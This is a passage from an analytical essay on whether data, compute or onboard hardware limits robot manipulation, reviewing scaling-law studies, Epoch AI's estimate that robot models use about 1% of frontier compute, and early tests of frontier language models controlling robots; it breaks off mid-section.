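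The formula also gives the best way to spend a compute budget. If *α* and *β* are equal, *N* and *D* should both grow with the square root of compute, so a laboratory with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the data to use it well. According to *Physical AI*, Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the size of language models and the amount of training data should grow at roughly the same rate. If robots follow the same pattern, cheaper compute makes robot data more valuable.

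*Physical AI* lists three assumptions behind this reasoning that hold less well for robot data. The first is that every unit of data is equally informative, but a hundred recordings of the same arm lifting the same cup are nearly identical. The second is that compute is the only resource to account for, but collecting robot data also takes robots, operators and time to reset the scene. The third is that lower loss means a better model. In the robomimic study, the version of a policy with the lowest validation loss did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate. Simchowitz and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulations, so falling loss is weaker evidence of a better model than rising success.

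### The price of halving failures

Forecasts of reliable manipulation depend heavily on how quickly failures fall as data grows. If a robot's failures are proportional to *D*<sup>−0.2</sup>, where *D* is the amount of training data, halving the failure rate takes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times the data. A policy that fails 40% of the time after 1,000 hours of data would fail 20% of the time after 32,000 hours and 10% after about a million. Reaching 1%, roughly what Rivière and Denain ask for in warehouses, would take 100,000 times as much data as reaching 10%. With an exponent of −0.5, it would take only 100 times as much.

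Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for scaling experiments and fitted a curve to each experiment with enough data points. Failure rates generally fell as a power law.

| Resource | Curves | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | −0.172 | 56 times |
| Training compute | 24 | −0.105 | 736 times |

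More data also helped much less with unfamiliar tasks. Based on the mean exponents, halving failures would take about six times as much data for tasks in the training data (−0.389) and almost 90 times as much for tasks outside it (−0.155).

These pooled exponents are weak evidence about what any particular robot will do. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, including its floor, and many of the experiments have only two or three data points. Sartor and Thompson left out those with two, but the curve can usually pass through three points exactly even if the power law is wrong. In the typical data experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the smallest, so even one halving lies outside the tested range. The analysis also concentrates on exponents between −1 and 0, which leaves out cases where more data made a robot worse. The increases in the table don't account for the floors, which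 could make halving impossible.

All 24 compute curves come from a single paper, which varied how many times a model passed through its data, and 20 of them concern fine-tuning. The figure of 736 therefore applies to training for longer on the same demonstrations, where the formula predicts poor returns, and not to training a larger model on more data.

Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But they compare robots' failure rates with language models' prediction loss, and there is no reason for the two to fall at the same speed.

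### Many places or many repetitions

Single experiments give better evidence because the robot, task and scoring stay the same. In one of the earliest, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy needs more demonstrations or more varied ones. People recorded demonstrations with handheld grippers, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on real robots in new places and with new objects.

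The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects. The exponents ranged from −0.446 to −0.844, so halving the gap took 2.3 to 4.7 times as many places or objects. With the number of places and objects fixed, extra demonstrations had no clear power-law effect, and beyond some threshold they stopped helping. Four people used this finding to collect enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks. The policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with unfamiliar objects.

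*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) suggests that variety is so valuable because physical conditions combine. Ten object positions, ten camera angles and ten materials make a thousand combinations, and a policy that has learned each condition separately may still fail when they occur together.

Lin and colleagues used the power law to predict that a score of 0.99 out of 1 for positioning a computer mouse would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, which a company could record. But they fitted each curve to only six points, too few to estimate a floor on the error, so they assumed there was none. If the error has a floor above 0.01, no number of combinations will bring the score to 0.99.

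A newer experiment did find a limit. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a diffusion policy a camera image with a box drawn around the target. They recorded 6,400 demonstrations of four real tasks, such as pouring water and fetching a drink. For each task, the data covered 16 kinds of object in four places. As they added kinds of object, the policy's score with unfamiliar objects rose by less each time, and the fitted curve levelled off. The best policies succeeded about 85% of the time in cluttered scenes. Sixteen kinds of object are few for inferring a ceiling, and the score partly rewarded speed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Neither settles whether variety alone can get a robot from 90% to 99%.

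### Video of people at work

Teleoperated demonstrations are slow to collect, so several laboratories now train on video from cameras that people wear while they work. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which an hour of such recording produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. Because the video contains no robot commands, software has to estimate the hand's movements and translate them into movements the robot can make.

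*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) comes close to an ideal test of how much additional human video helps. The researchers trained five versions of a model, with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video. They kept the robot data, simulated data, network and number of training steps the same, and repeated the smaller video sets so that every version used the same training compute. They then tested each version on a real robot, with 20 trials on each of four tasks. Success rose with every increase in video, and the first 1,958 hours already brought a substantial gain.

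*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used more video and a more demanding robot. The team, mostly from Nvidia, gathered 20,854 hours of video and trained models on subsets of about 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Each model then learned five tasks from at most 100 robot demonstrations per task, on a humanoid whose hands have 22 movable joints. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe.

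The average score on the real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score measures partial progress, not success rate. A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times earns 0.6, even if the cap never comes off. If the gap to a perfect score of 1 follows a power law, these two endpoints imply an exponent of about −0.29, so halving the gap would take about 11 times as much video.

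Zheng and colleagues also fitted a law to the model's error in predicting human hand movements,

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*,

and it matched their five points almost perfectly. They describe *D* as hours, but with *D* in hours the error would become negative at about 3,000. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. Even then the predicted error reaches zero at about three million hours, so the straight line has to bend somewhere before that. The law describes the tested range well but is a poor guide to datasets a hundred times larger.

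In the same experiment, using more compute to train for longer stopped helping when data were short. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, the prediction error fell at first, then levelled off or rose as the model began to memorise its examples. With 10,000 hours or more, the error kept falling until training ended.

A small amount of well-matched data can also make a large difference, so total hours are a crude measure of *D*. In a separate test, the team added a middle training stage that used 50 hours of footage of people and four hours of footage of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching camera positions. The model then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Models trained without the large video set failed, as did models trained without the middle stage.

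### Pretraining on many tasks

Robot experiments often involve ten or twenty trials, run by people who know which policy they are testing. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports a comparison based on 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. The team pretrained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, fine-tuned it on single tasks, and compared it with policies trained on those tasks alone. The operators didn't know which policy was running, and software helped them restore the same starting scene for each policy.

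When fine-tuned on a new task, pretrained models matched single-task policies with three to five times less data for that task. In a test where a real robot set a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The advantage also grew when conditions changed. In simulation, the pretrained model was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers altered the scenes.

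The gains were uneven. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did no better overall than the single-task policies. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model did not move in 89 of 200 trials. The team made the tasks hard enough to aim for success rates around 50%, so that differences would be visible. The absolute rates are therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to being useful.

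The researchers pretrained additional models on a quarter, half and all of their own tasks, and on all of them plus public data. When only 15% of each new task's demonstrations were available for fine-tuning, progress on five new tasks rose steadily with more pretraining. With plenty of demonstrations, a model with less pretraining could be enough. These experiments ran only in simulation, and they measured partial progress because full successes were too rare to compare. The number of tasks and hours also increased together, so the results can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

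### Larger models and more compute

The company Generalist AI, which has trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, has found evidence that model size can become the limit. According to *Physical AI*, the company found that prediction error after fine-tuning fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. For the small models, the formula's *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> term had become the larger source of error, and reducing it takes compute. This supports the view that compute becomes the bottleneck once data are plentiful. But the company measured prediction errors on its own tasks and published them in a blog post, without the corresponding success rates.

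*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of compute. The Meta team trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 9.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All the models used the same 23 public datasets, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, so the data did not vary with compute.

The models choose actions by planning instead of imitation:

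1. A fixed image network turns each camera picture into features, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
2. The world model predicts how the features will change after a proposed action, and can chain several such predictions together.
3. A person supplies a picture of the finished task.
4. The program tries out many action sequences in the world model and picks the one whose predicted features end up closest to those of the picture. The robot acts, takes a new picture and plans again.

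In simulated kitchens, models gained abilities in order of difficulty as training compute increased. Moving the gripper to a given position took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of training, and doing so while holding an object took about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Reaching around an obstacle began to work at about 10<sup>21</sup>. Only models trained with more than about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, all with at least two billion parameters, could push an object towards a target. The pushing test was lenient, since it counted any movement of the object towards the target as a success.

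More compute also helped on a real arm. Success rates generally rose with model size, and the two largest models scored as follows.

| Model | Grasp (%) | Lift (%) | Pick and place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |

By the marginal test, this is good evidence for the forecast's third step, because real-world success rose while the dataset stayed fixed. The larger models also got more training compute, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from size or from longer training, but both use more compute.

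The remaining room for improvement looks small, however. Zholus and colleagues fitted prediction error to

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*<sup>*α* − *γ* ln *C*</sup>,

where *C* is training compute. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest models closely. On recordings from a real robot, the fitted floor *E* is 0.218, and by the formula the largest training run ends only a few per cent above it. Because the dataset never changed, this *E* includes the data term *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> of the usual formula. The researchers conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more diverse, robot data and not just more parameters.

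The floor also depends on how the model learns. When the team first trained models to predict two steps ahead, compute had only a weak effect on reaching around obstacles, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Training them to predict ten steps ahead restored the benefit of scale and lowered the floor. More compute therefore made much difference on this task only after the researchers changed the training method. Symmetry similarly lowered the whole error curve in Brehmer and colleagues' physics problem.

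Self-driving cars provide some evidence of how scaling works with far more data. *Physical AI* describes a study that used 500,000 hours of driving, in which the model's driving and loss both improved as compute grew. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. But cars can record this data during ordinary driving, whereas few robots are yet handling objects in homes.

### Tight tolerances

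In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much data a robot needs to do one familiar thing precisely, whereas most scaling studies measure how well a robot copes with new things. (This Tsinghua University team is not the one that trained π<sub>0.6</sub> to insert screws.) The Tsinghua team trained over a hundred policies in simulation on three tasks, including inserting a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

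At each clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent was weaker for tighter fits. The table's last column gives the number of demonstrations needed for 90% success, calculated from the published curves assuming they use natural logarithms.

| Clearance | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6 times | about 28,000 |
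| 7 mm | −0.58 | 3.3 times | about 100,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 4.1 times | about 500,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 7.2 times | about 2 million |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 38 times | about 200 million |

The researchers summarise the pattern in a second law,

log *n* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *k*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, *P* is the clearance, and *m*, *k* and *c* are fitted constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, *c* is 2.35 mm, so by this law no amount of the same kind of data would teach the robot to insert a peg with 2 mm to spare. The published constants for 90% success give even larger numbers than the table, reaching tens of billions at 4 mm, so the general shape is more trustworthy than any of the counts.

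The limit *c* depends on the whole system. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85 mm, and changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The script that produced the original demonstrations made two careful adjustments at the mouth of the hole, which made the next action hard to predict from an image. A different script went straight in. It failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes, and policies learned better from these. A laboratory stuck on a tight insertion may therefore gain more from a better camera or clearer demonstrations than from a hundred times the data.

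Model size mattered too. On a task of rolling a ball to a target, a standard network did not clearly improve with more data until the researchers enlarged it, after which its performance followed the power law. Compute limited performance there, though that limit was easy to relax.

These policies were tested in simulation, learned only by imitation, and in most cases had to infer small misalignments from images. The law may not apply to a robot that practises, since a few hours of practice greatly improved π<sub>0.6</sub> at inserting real screws. The law therefore suggests that collecting more demonstrations is a poor way to gain precision, but it doesn't show that learned robots can't be precise.

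### Which resource was scarce

The studies differ in what they varied and in whether a real robot got better.

| Study | What changed | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Places and objects in the data | Score rose |
| Wu and colleagues | Kinds of object in the data | Score rose, then levelled off |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Human video, with training steps fixed | Success rose |
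| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | Partial-progress score rose |
| Toyota Research Institute | Amount of pretraining data | None, simulation only |
| Generalist AI | Pretraining data and model size | None, prediction error only |
| Zholus and colleagues | Compute, with data fixed | Success rose |
| *The Curse of Precision* | Demonstrations and clearance | None, simulation only |

More data improved real robots' performance in four studies and more compute did in one, though that count partly reflects what researchers chose to test. A direct comparison of *P*(2*D*) with *P*(2*C*) would require varying data and compute separately and measuring success on a real robot each time. No study in the table did this, and none compared data and compute at equal cost. The two experiments that come closest both suggest that a laboratory with a few thousand hours of data soon runs out of useful ways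 to apply more compute to it. Zheng and colleagues' models stopped benefiting from further training when they had little video, and Zholus and colleagues' largest models were nearing the floor set by their dataset and training method.

### Using compute to make data

A laboratory could escape the data floor if its computers could produce the missing data, as in Peike Li's strong version of the optimistic case. Simulators already produce data in bulk. According to *Physical AI*, Nvidia's GR00T N1 project generated 780,000 simulated recordings in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. In another project, InternData-A1, researchers pretrained a copy of π<sub>0</sub> on 630,000 simulated recordings alone. On both simulated and real tasks, it matched the official π<sub>0</sub>, which had learned largely from real robots.

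On four tasks where the simulated and real setups were closely matched, fewer than 1,600 simulated recordings were as useful as 200 real ones, which is fewer than eight for each real one. If compute keeps getting cheaper, eight simulated recordings will cost far less than one real one.

Substituting simulated data for real data has worked best in tasks where success depends mainly on geometry, such as grasping and placing. In a controlled study of pushing objects across a table, adding simulated data when real data were scarce multiplied success rates by two to seven, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew. Making the simulated physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic. For tasks that depend on contact, such as pressing a plug into a tight socket, engineers first have to measure friction and flexibility on real hardware. If the simulator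 leaves out the bending of the plug's cable, every recording it generates will contain the same error.

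## Accounts of how much compute robot models use

Scaling experiments measure how extra compute affects performance. The amount of compute laboratories choose to use is a different kind of evidence, and the main figure is still Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that the largest manipulation models use 1% as much compute as frontier models. The conclusions it supports about bottlenecks depend heavily on how Epoch AI counted.

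### The 1% estimate

The researchers collected robot models tested on a real manipulation task and could estimate training compute for 26 of them. They kept the 14 leading models, those among the five largest when released, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. They did the same for AI models of all kinds since 2018. In August 2025, the frontier line was at about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the robot line was at about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly 100 times lower.

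By these fits, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year for robot models and about fivefold a year for frontier models, so robot models stayed about three years behind.

The 1% figure is rough. The 90% interval for the robot line alone runs from 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and all the 2025 robot models in the dataset fall below the line. The table compares four robot models with Grok 4, the largest language model in the dataset.

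| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.5% |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.01% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100% |

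Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier. Its language model, PaLM, was one of the largest at the time and chose which skill the robot should try next, while much smaller networks moved the arm. Google did not train PaLM further for this purpose, but the dataset still includes all of PaLM's compute in the system's total. It does the same for Inner Monologue, another PaLM-based system from the summer of 2022. By this count, there was almost no gap that year.

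### What the count includes and leaves out

Epoch AI's figure for PaLM-SayCan counts all the training ever received by the parameters that affect the robot's actions. Epoch AI applies the same rule to other models. RT-2's total, for example, includes the training of the vision-language model PaLI-X and of the image network and language model from which Google built it.

The rule exists because earlier training can improve a robot's perception and planning. For example, according to Understanding AI, RT-1 had 35 million parameters and its successor, RT-2, had billions, and the RT-2 team reported significant improvements with new objects, scenes and instructions.

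Training on robot data takes much less compute. Among the ten models for which the researchers could separate it out, GR00T N1.5 used the most, at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 0.05% of the frontier line. Nvidia trained that model on about 1,000 H100 chips. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would have taken about three days.

The count excludes compute used to run simulations or generate training data. Nvidia's Cosmos world models produced some of the data for GR00T N1, and the largest of them took an estimated 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about 20 times the total that the dataset gives for GR00T N1. Not all of that compute should be attributed to GR00T N1, since Cosmos has other uses. But the exclusion matters for the forecast, because the best argument that compute will solve manipulation is that it can be used to generate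 data. The Decoder (2026) describes Nvidia as wanting to replace robotics' data problem with a compute problem. If the whole field did this, its compute use could rise enormously while the published gap stayed at 1%.

The researchers could not estimate compute even to within 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30) for most published work, so they left out many systems, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. That model builds on Google's general-purpose Gemini models, so it might have been the largest under the counting rule. A July 2025 search of papers and industry news found no convincing evidence of larger training runs, but companies often don't publish such figures.

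### Does low use mean low value?

Epoch AI's argument that compute is not the blocker can be set out as follows:

1. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train far larger models.
2. So those laboratories could have used more compute on robots.
3. They would have done so if they had expected it to help much.
4. So something else limits robots, probably a shortage of data and perhaps hardware.

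The part of step 4 about data relies on separate evidence from private correspondence with robotics experts and from public statements. One of these statements was a talk at a 2024 robotics conference that compared large public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Kanishka Rao, director of robotics at Google DeepMind, makes the same complaint about data in a quotation that opens *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture*, a blog post by the data-software company Eventual.

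Step 1 is only partly true of the dataset. Five of its 11 models from 2024 and 2025 come from Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The others come from start-ups and university-led groups, which may simply have had less money. Compute can limit a university laboratory even if it doesn't limit Google. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes pretraining that takes on the order of a thousand GPU-hours as a serious barrier, while the cluster that trained GR00T N1.5 provides that many GPU-hours in an hour. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) predicts that most practitioners will fine-tune someone else's model for this kind of reason.

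Step 3 does not account for the other uses a laboratory has for its chips. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips will put them where they earn the most, and according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for language-model output seemed in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the supply of compute. Chips that answer programmers' questions bring in money now, so a laboratory might leave its robot team short even though more compute would produce better robots. Low use therefore shows that robots were not the most profitable use of compute, but it does not show that more compute would fail to improve them.

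The laboratories may also have been wrong about step 3, or not yet have known how to use the compute. Language models are a precedent. In the same dataset, GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in February 2019, and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in May 2020, about 160 times as much. Compute was holding language models back in 2019 even though they used little of it. For robots, Zholus and colleagues found that pushing objects only began to work above about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which suggests that small training runs can fail to show what larger ones would achieve. Unlike robot developers, however, GPT-3's developers had a ready supply of suitable training data in the internet's text.

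So the 1% figure makes a compute shortage less likely at the richest laboratories, but the case for data as the bottleneck depends more on the scaling experiments. humanoid.guide's *Compute Is Destiny* (2026) reports that a panel of AI developers could not agree whether the bottleneck was compute, architecture, energy or synthetic data, although only one of the four speakers came from a robotics company.

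### The overhang

Epoch AI calls the unused capacity a compute "overhang". If data or hardware stopped holding robots back, a laboratory with frontier-scale clusters could train a robot model with 100 times the compute almost at once. That increase would take three years at the trend's pace, so a forecast that extended the trend would then be too low.

The size of the jump is uncertain. If robots scale as language models do, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times the data. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, that removes about 40% of failures, so a robot that failed 30% of the time would fail 18% of the time. That would be a large gain for one step, but still far short of the reliability warehouses need. Sartor and Thompson's pooled exponents are uncertain, and the gain could be much larger if more compute let robots use kinds of data that are useless to them now.

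Michael suggests that an advanced general-purpose model might infer the robot actions missing from existing video, and might also build much more realistic simulations. She warns that robots could then improve faster than a scaling law fitted to today's methods would predict. But she also notes that coding agents haven't yet sped up robotics dramatically, which may mean there is no substitute for slowly collecting data in the real world.

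The supply of data has grown quickly. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report, up from the 270,000 hours reported earlier. Xiaomi pretrained a robot model on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation recordings from over 1,700 scenes. Zholus and colleagues had 6,692 hours. If a shortage of data kept compute idle in 2025, developers with datasets this large should now be training much bigger models. Published compute figures for those models would be a good test of the overhang argument.

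### Estimates since August 2025

Figures for how much compute robot models use are scarce. The ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 3 December 2026, include no new estimate for robots. If the compute used by frontier models has kept growing at its earlier rate, it is now about eight times what it was in August 2025, and robot models would need about eight times as much as they used then to stay at 1% of it.

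The training compute reported in individual papers varies widely between laboratories. Zholus and colleagues' largest run used 9.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the robot-specific record of 2025. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) puts one ordinary policy training run at about 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, not counting the earlier training of the vision-language model inside the policy. A single H100 could do that run in about a day. The larger run used more than 2,000 times as much compute.

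More developers with large computing clusters may soon have a reason to use them on robots. The news digest *Robotics & physical AI*, from AIAIAI.FYI, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that the Chinese language-model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are moving into robot models.

### When a frontier language model controls the robot

The 1% estimate compares two groups of models, and in 2026 the groups began to overlap. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a language model such as Claude acting as the "puppeteer" of a robot body, using the robot as a tool the way it uses a calculator or a web browser. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) applied unmodified coding-agent software to manipulation. Michael thinks it is more likely that frontier models will first make the high-level decisions and call a vision-language-action model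 for the movements. Anthropic has tested its models in both roles.

In either role, the frontier model's parameters affect what the robot does. Under the counting rule, the robot's training compute then includes all the compute used to train that model, and the gap closes. This is an inference from the rule that Epoch AI has not drawn itself, and the system would also have to be tested on a real manipulation task to meet the dataset's requirements. PaLM-SayCan is a precedent, but the gap reopened after 2022 because developers turned to smaller models, such as the 3-billion-parameter model in π<sub>0</sub> and the 7-billion-parameter model in Figure's Helix.

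A frontier model used to control a robot has had perhaps a hundred times the training compute of a specialised robot model, but it may have learned from very little manipulation data. If it handles objects well, general training can replace much of the robot data that laboratories now collect slowly, and the forecast's claim about compute becomes more plausible. If it recognises cups but cannot pick them up, the extra compute has gone into the wrong kind of learning. Delay complicates the comparison, since a model may produce the right movement command too late. Isola grants that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but he suspects the limitations can be overcome.

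### Compute on board

Developers train a model once, in a data centre, but a robot needs compute whenever it moves. Isola notes that most robots currently run their models on the device. The relevant measure is the control rate, the number of commands the policy sends per second. A policy that outputs actions in chunks can run less often than it sends commands. π<sub>0.6</sub>, for example, needs to run only 2.5 times a second if it executes 20 actions from each chunk.

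*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that a policy called MolmoBot uses 11.93 trillion operations to produce one chunk of actions. The total covers one pass through an image encoder, one through a vision-language model and ten denoising passes through the action expert. At two and a half chunks a second, that is about 30 trillion operations per second. According to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research*, the Jetson Thor computer inside Nvidia's humanoid for researchers can do up to 2,070 trillion operations per second at 4-bit precision, and the robot's battery lasts about three hours.

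In theory that leaves plenty of compute to spare. In practice a chip serving one robot rarely runs near its peak speed, because it has to fetch billions of parameters from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with each. Even so, robots can now carry fairly large models on board. In March 2025 the vision-language part of *GR00T N1* (2025) ran ten times a second on an L40, a data-centre card. *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot*, by topicqueue, cites Nvidia's figure of roughly 15 runs a second on Jetson Thor for Cosmos 3 Edge, a world model with 4 billion parameters. Each run produces 32 actions.

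Cheaper robots have less memory and power for running models. The entry-level Jetson Orin Nano 2 has 8 GB of memory and a 15-watt mode, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 robotics computer for entry-level Edge AI*. π<sub>0.5</sub> has 3.62 billion parameters, which take up 7.2 GB at two bytes each, leaving little memory for anything else.

Engineers have several ways to make a policy fit:

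- They can store each parameter with fewer bits. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* is a tutorial for running π<sub>0.5</sub> at 8-bit precision.
- They can skip work that doesn't affect the action. The MolmoBot researchers changed which layers of the vision-language model the action expert reads, so that the program could stop before the last ones. This cut the cost of a chunk to 7.64 trillion operations. The same change saves little on π<sub>0.5</sub>, whose action expert already reuses earlier results.
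- They can remove parameters. Multiverse Computing made π<sub>0.5</sub> about 60% smaller, and EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) reports that the result, called Ash, ran on an onboard computer where the original ran out of memory.

Ash also provides something close to the marginal test. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), a machine-written article about the company's own simulated tests, reports that the original π<sub>0.5</sub> scored 20.5% on one benchmark. Further training on simulated data raised the full-size model's score by about nine points, to 29.9%. The shrunken version scored 30.8%, so more than half the model could be removed without a measurable loss. The small model made about four decisions a second, using about 5 joules for each, or 20 watts. Its score is still poor, but a shortage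 of onboard compute doesn't explain it.

Onboard computing limits may nevertheless explain part of the 1% gap. If a robot can carry only a 4-billion-parameter model, training that model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about four quadrillion tokens of data by the 6*ND* formula. That is over 250 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, by the same formula. A laboratory could get around this by training a large model and using it to teach a small one, or by running the large model in the cloud. Isola points out that a robot controlled from the cloud needs an internet connection but no new onboard chips, though the connection adds delay.

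### Is there an affordable ceiling?

The overhang argument assumes that frontier-scale training will stay affordable. In 2020 that looked doubtful to Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. (Neil Thompson later co-wrote the survey of robot scaling experiments with Sartor.) Their theoretical argument has four steps:

1. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must grow with the number of examples, *n*.
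2. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as *n*².
3. Error falls no faster than 1/√*n*, so halving it takes at least four times the examples.
4. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4², or 16, times the compute.

Actual systems did worse. Thompson and colleagues used data from 1,058 papers on several applications. They found that error on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell as compute to the power −0.11, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. Even on the more optimistic of two projections, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more computing and cost around $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stagnate.

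Budgets have grown much more than was expected in 2020. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $100 billion is now about five weeks' worth, though no one has spent that much on labelling photographs. The 2020 argument may have been right about how steeply costs rise but wrong about how much companies would be willing to spend.

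OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI cannot keep accelerating indefinitely. They used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which let their compute grow faster than the total supply. Once they hold most of that supply, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on how fast the world can produce compute, and speeding up production from nearly $1 trillion a year would take dramatic economic changes.

As of the last estimate, robot models could use a hundred times as much compute before reaching the 2025 frontier. But if their failures fell with compute as slowly as ImageNet errors did, that increase would remove only about 40% of them, so a robot that now drops one cup in ten would drop one in 17.

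## Robot tests of general-purpose language models

Until the summer of 2026, frontier language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's movements directly, despite all their training compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within weeks, people used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and to slice cucumbers. Researchers and companies have since run trials and counted the successes, and the results are less impressive but still surprising.

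### Ways to connect a language model to a robot

A language model writes text, so engineers have to decide what that text controls. Take a robot that has to put a mug on a shelf:

1. The model can write a program that finds the mug in the camera image, plans a path and closes the gripper. The program then runs without the model.
2. It can choose from a library of skills that engineers have prepared, such as "walk to the shelf" or "grasp with the right hand".
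3. It can name target positions. The model looks at the camera images and writes out where the gripper should go next, as three coordinates, three angles and a number for how far to open. A conventional controller then works out the joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics.
4. It can supervise a trained policy. A vision-language-action model proposes each movement, and the language model accepts it, edits it or replaces it.

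A harness is the software that passes images to the model and carries out its answers. Anthropic's study *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) also tested two harder arrangements. In one, the model set the torque of each motor. In the other, it designed and trained its own policy by reinforcement learning.

The choice of arrangement matters a great deal. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared three arrangements on one two-armed robot, all using GPT-6 Astra and the same low-level controller. The easier test had one object and one container. The harder test had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object in the correct container. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

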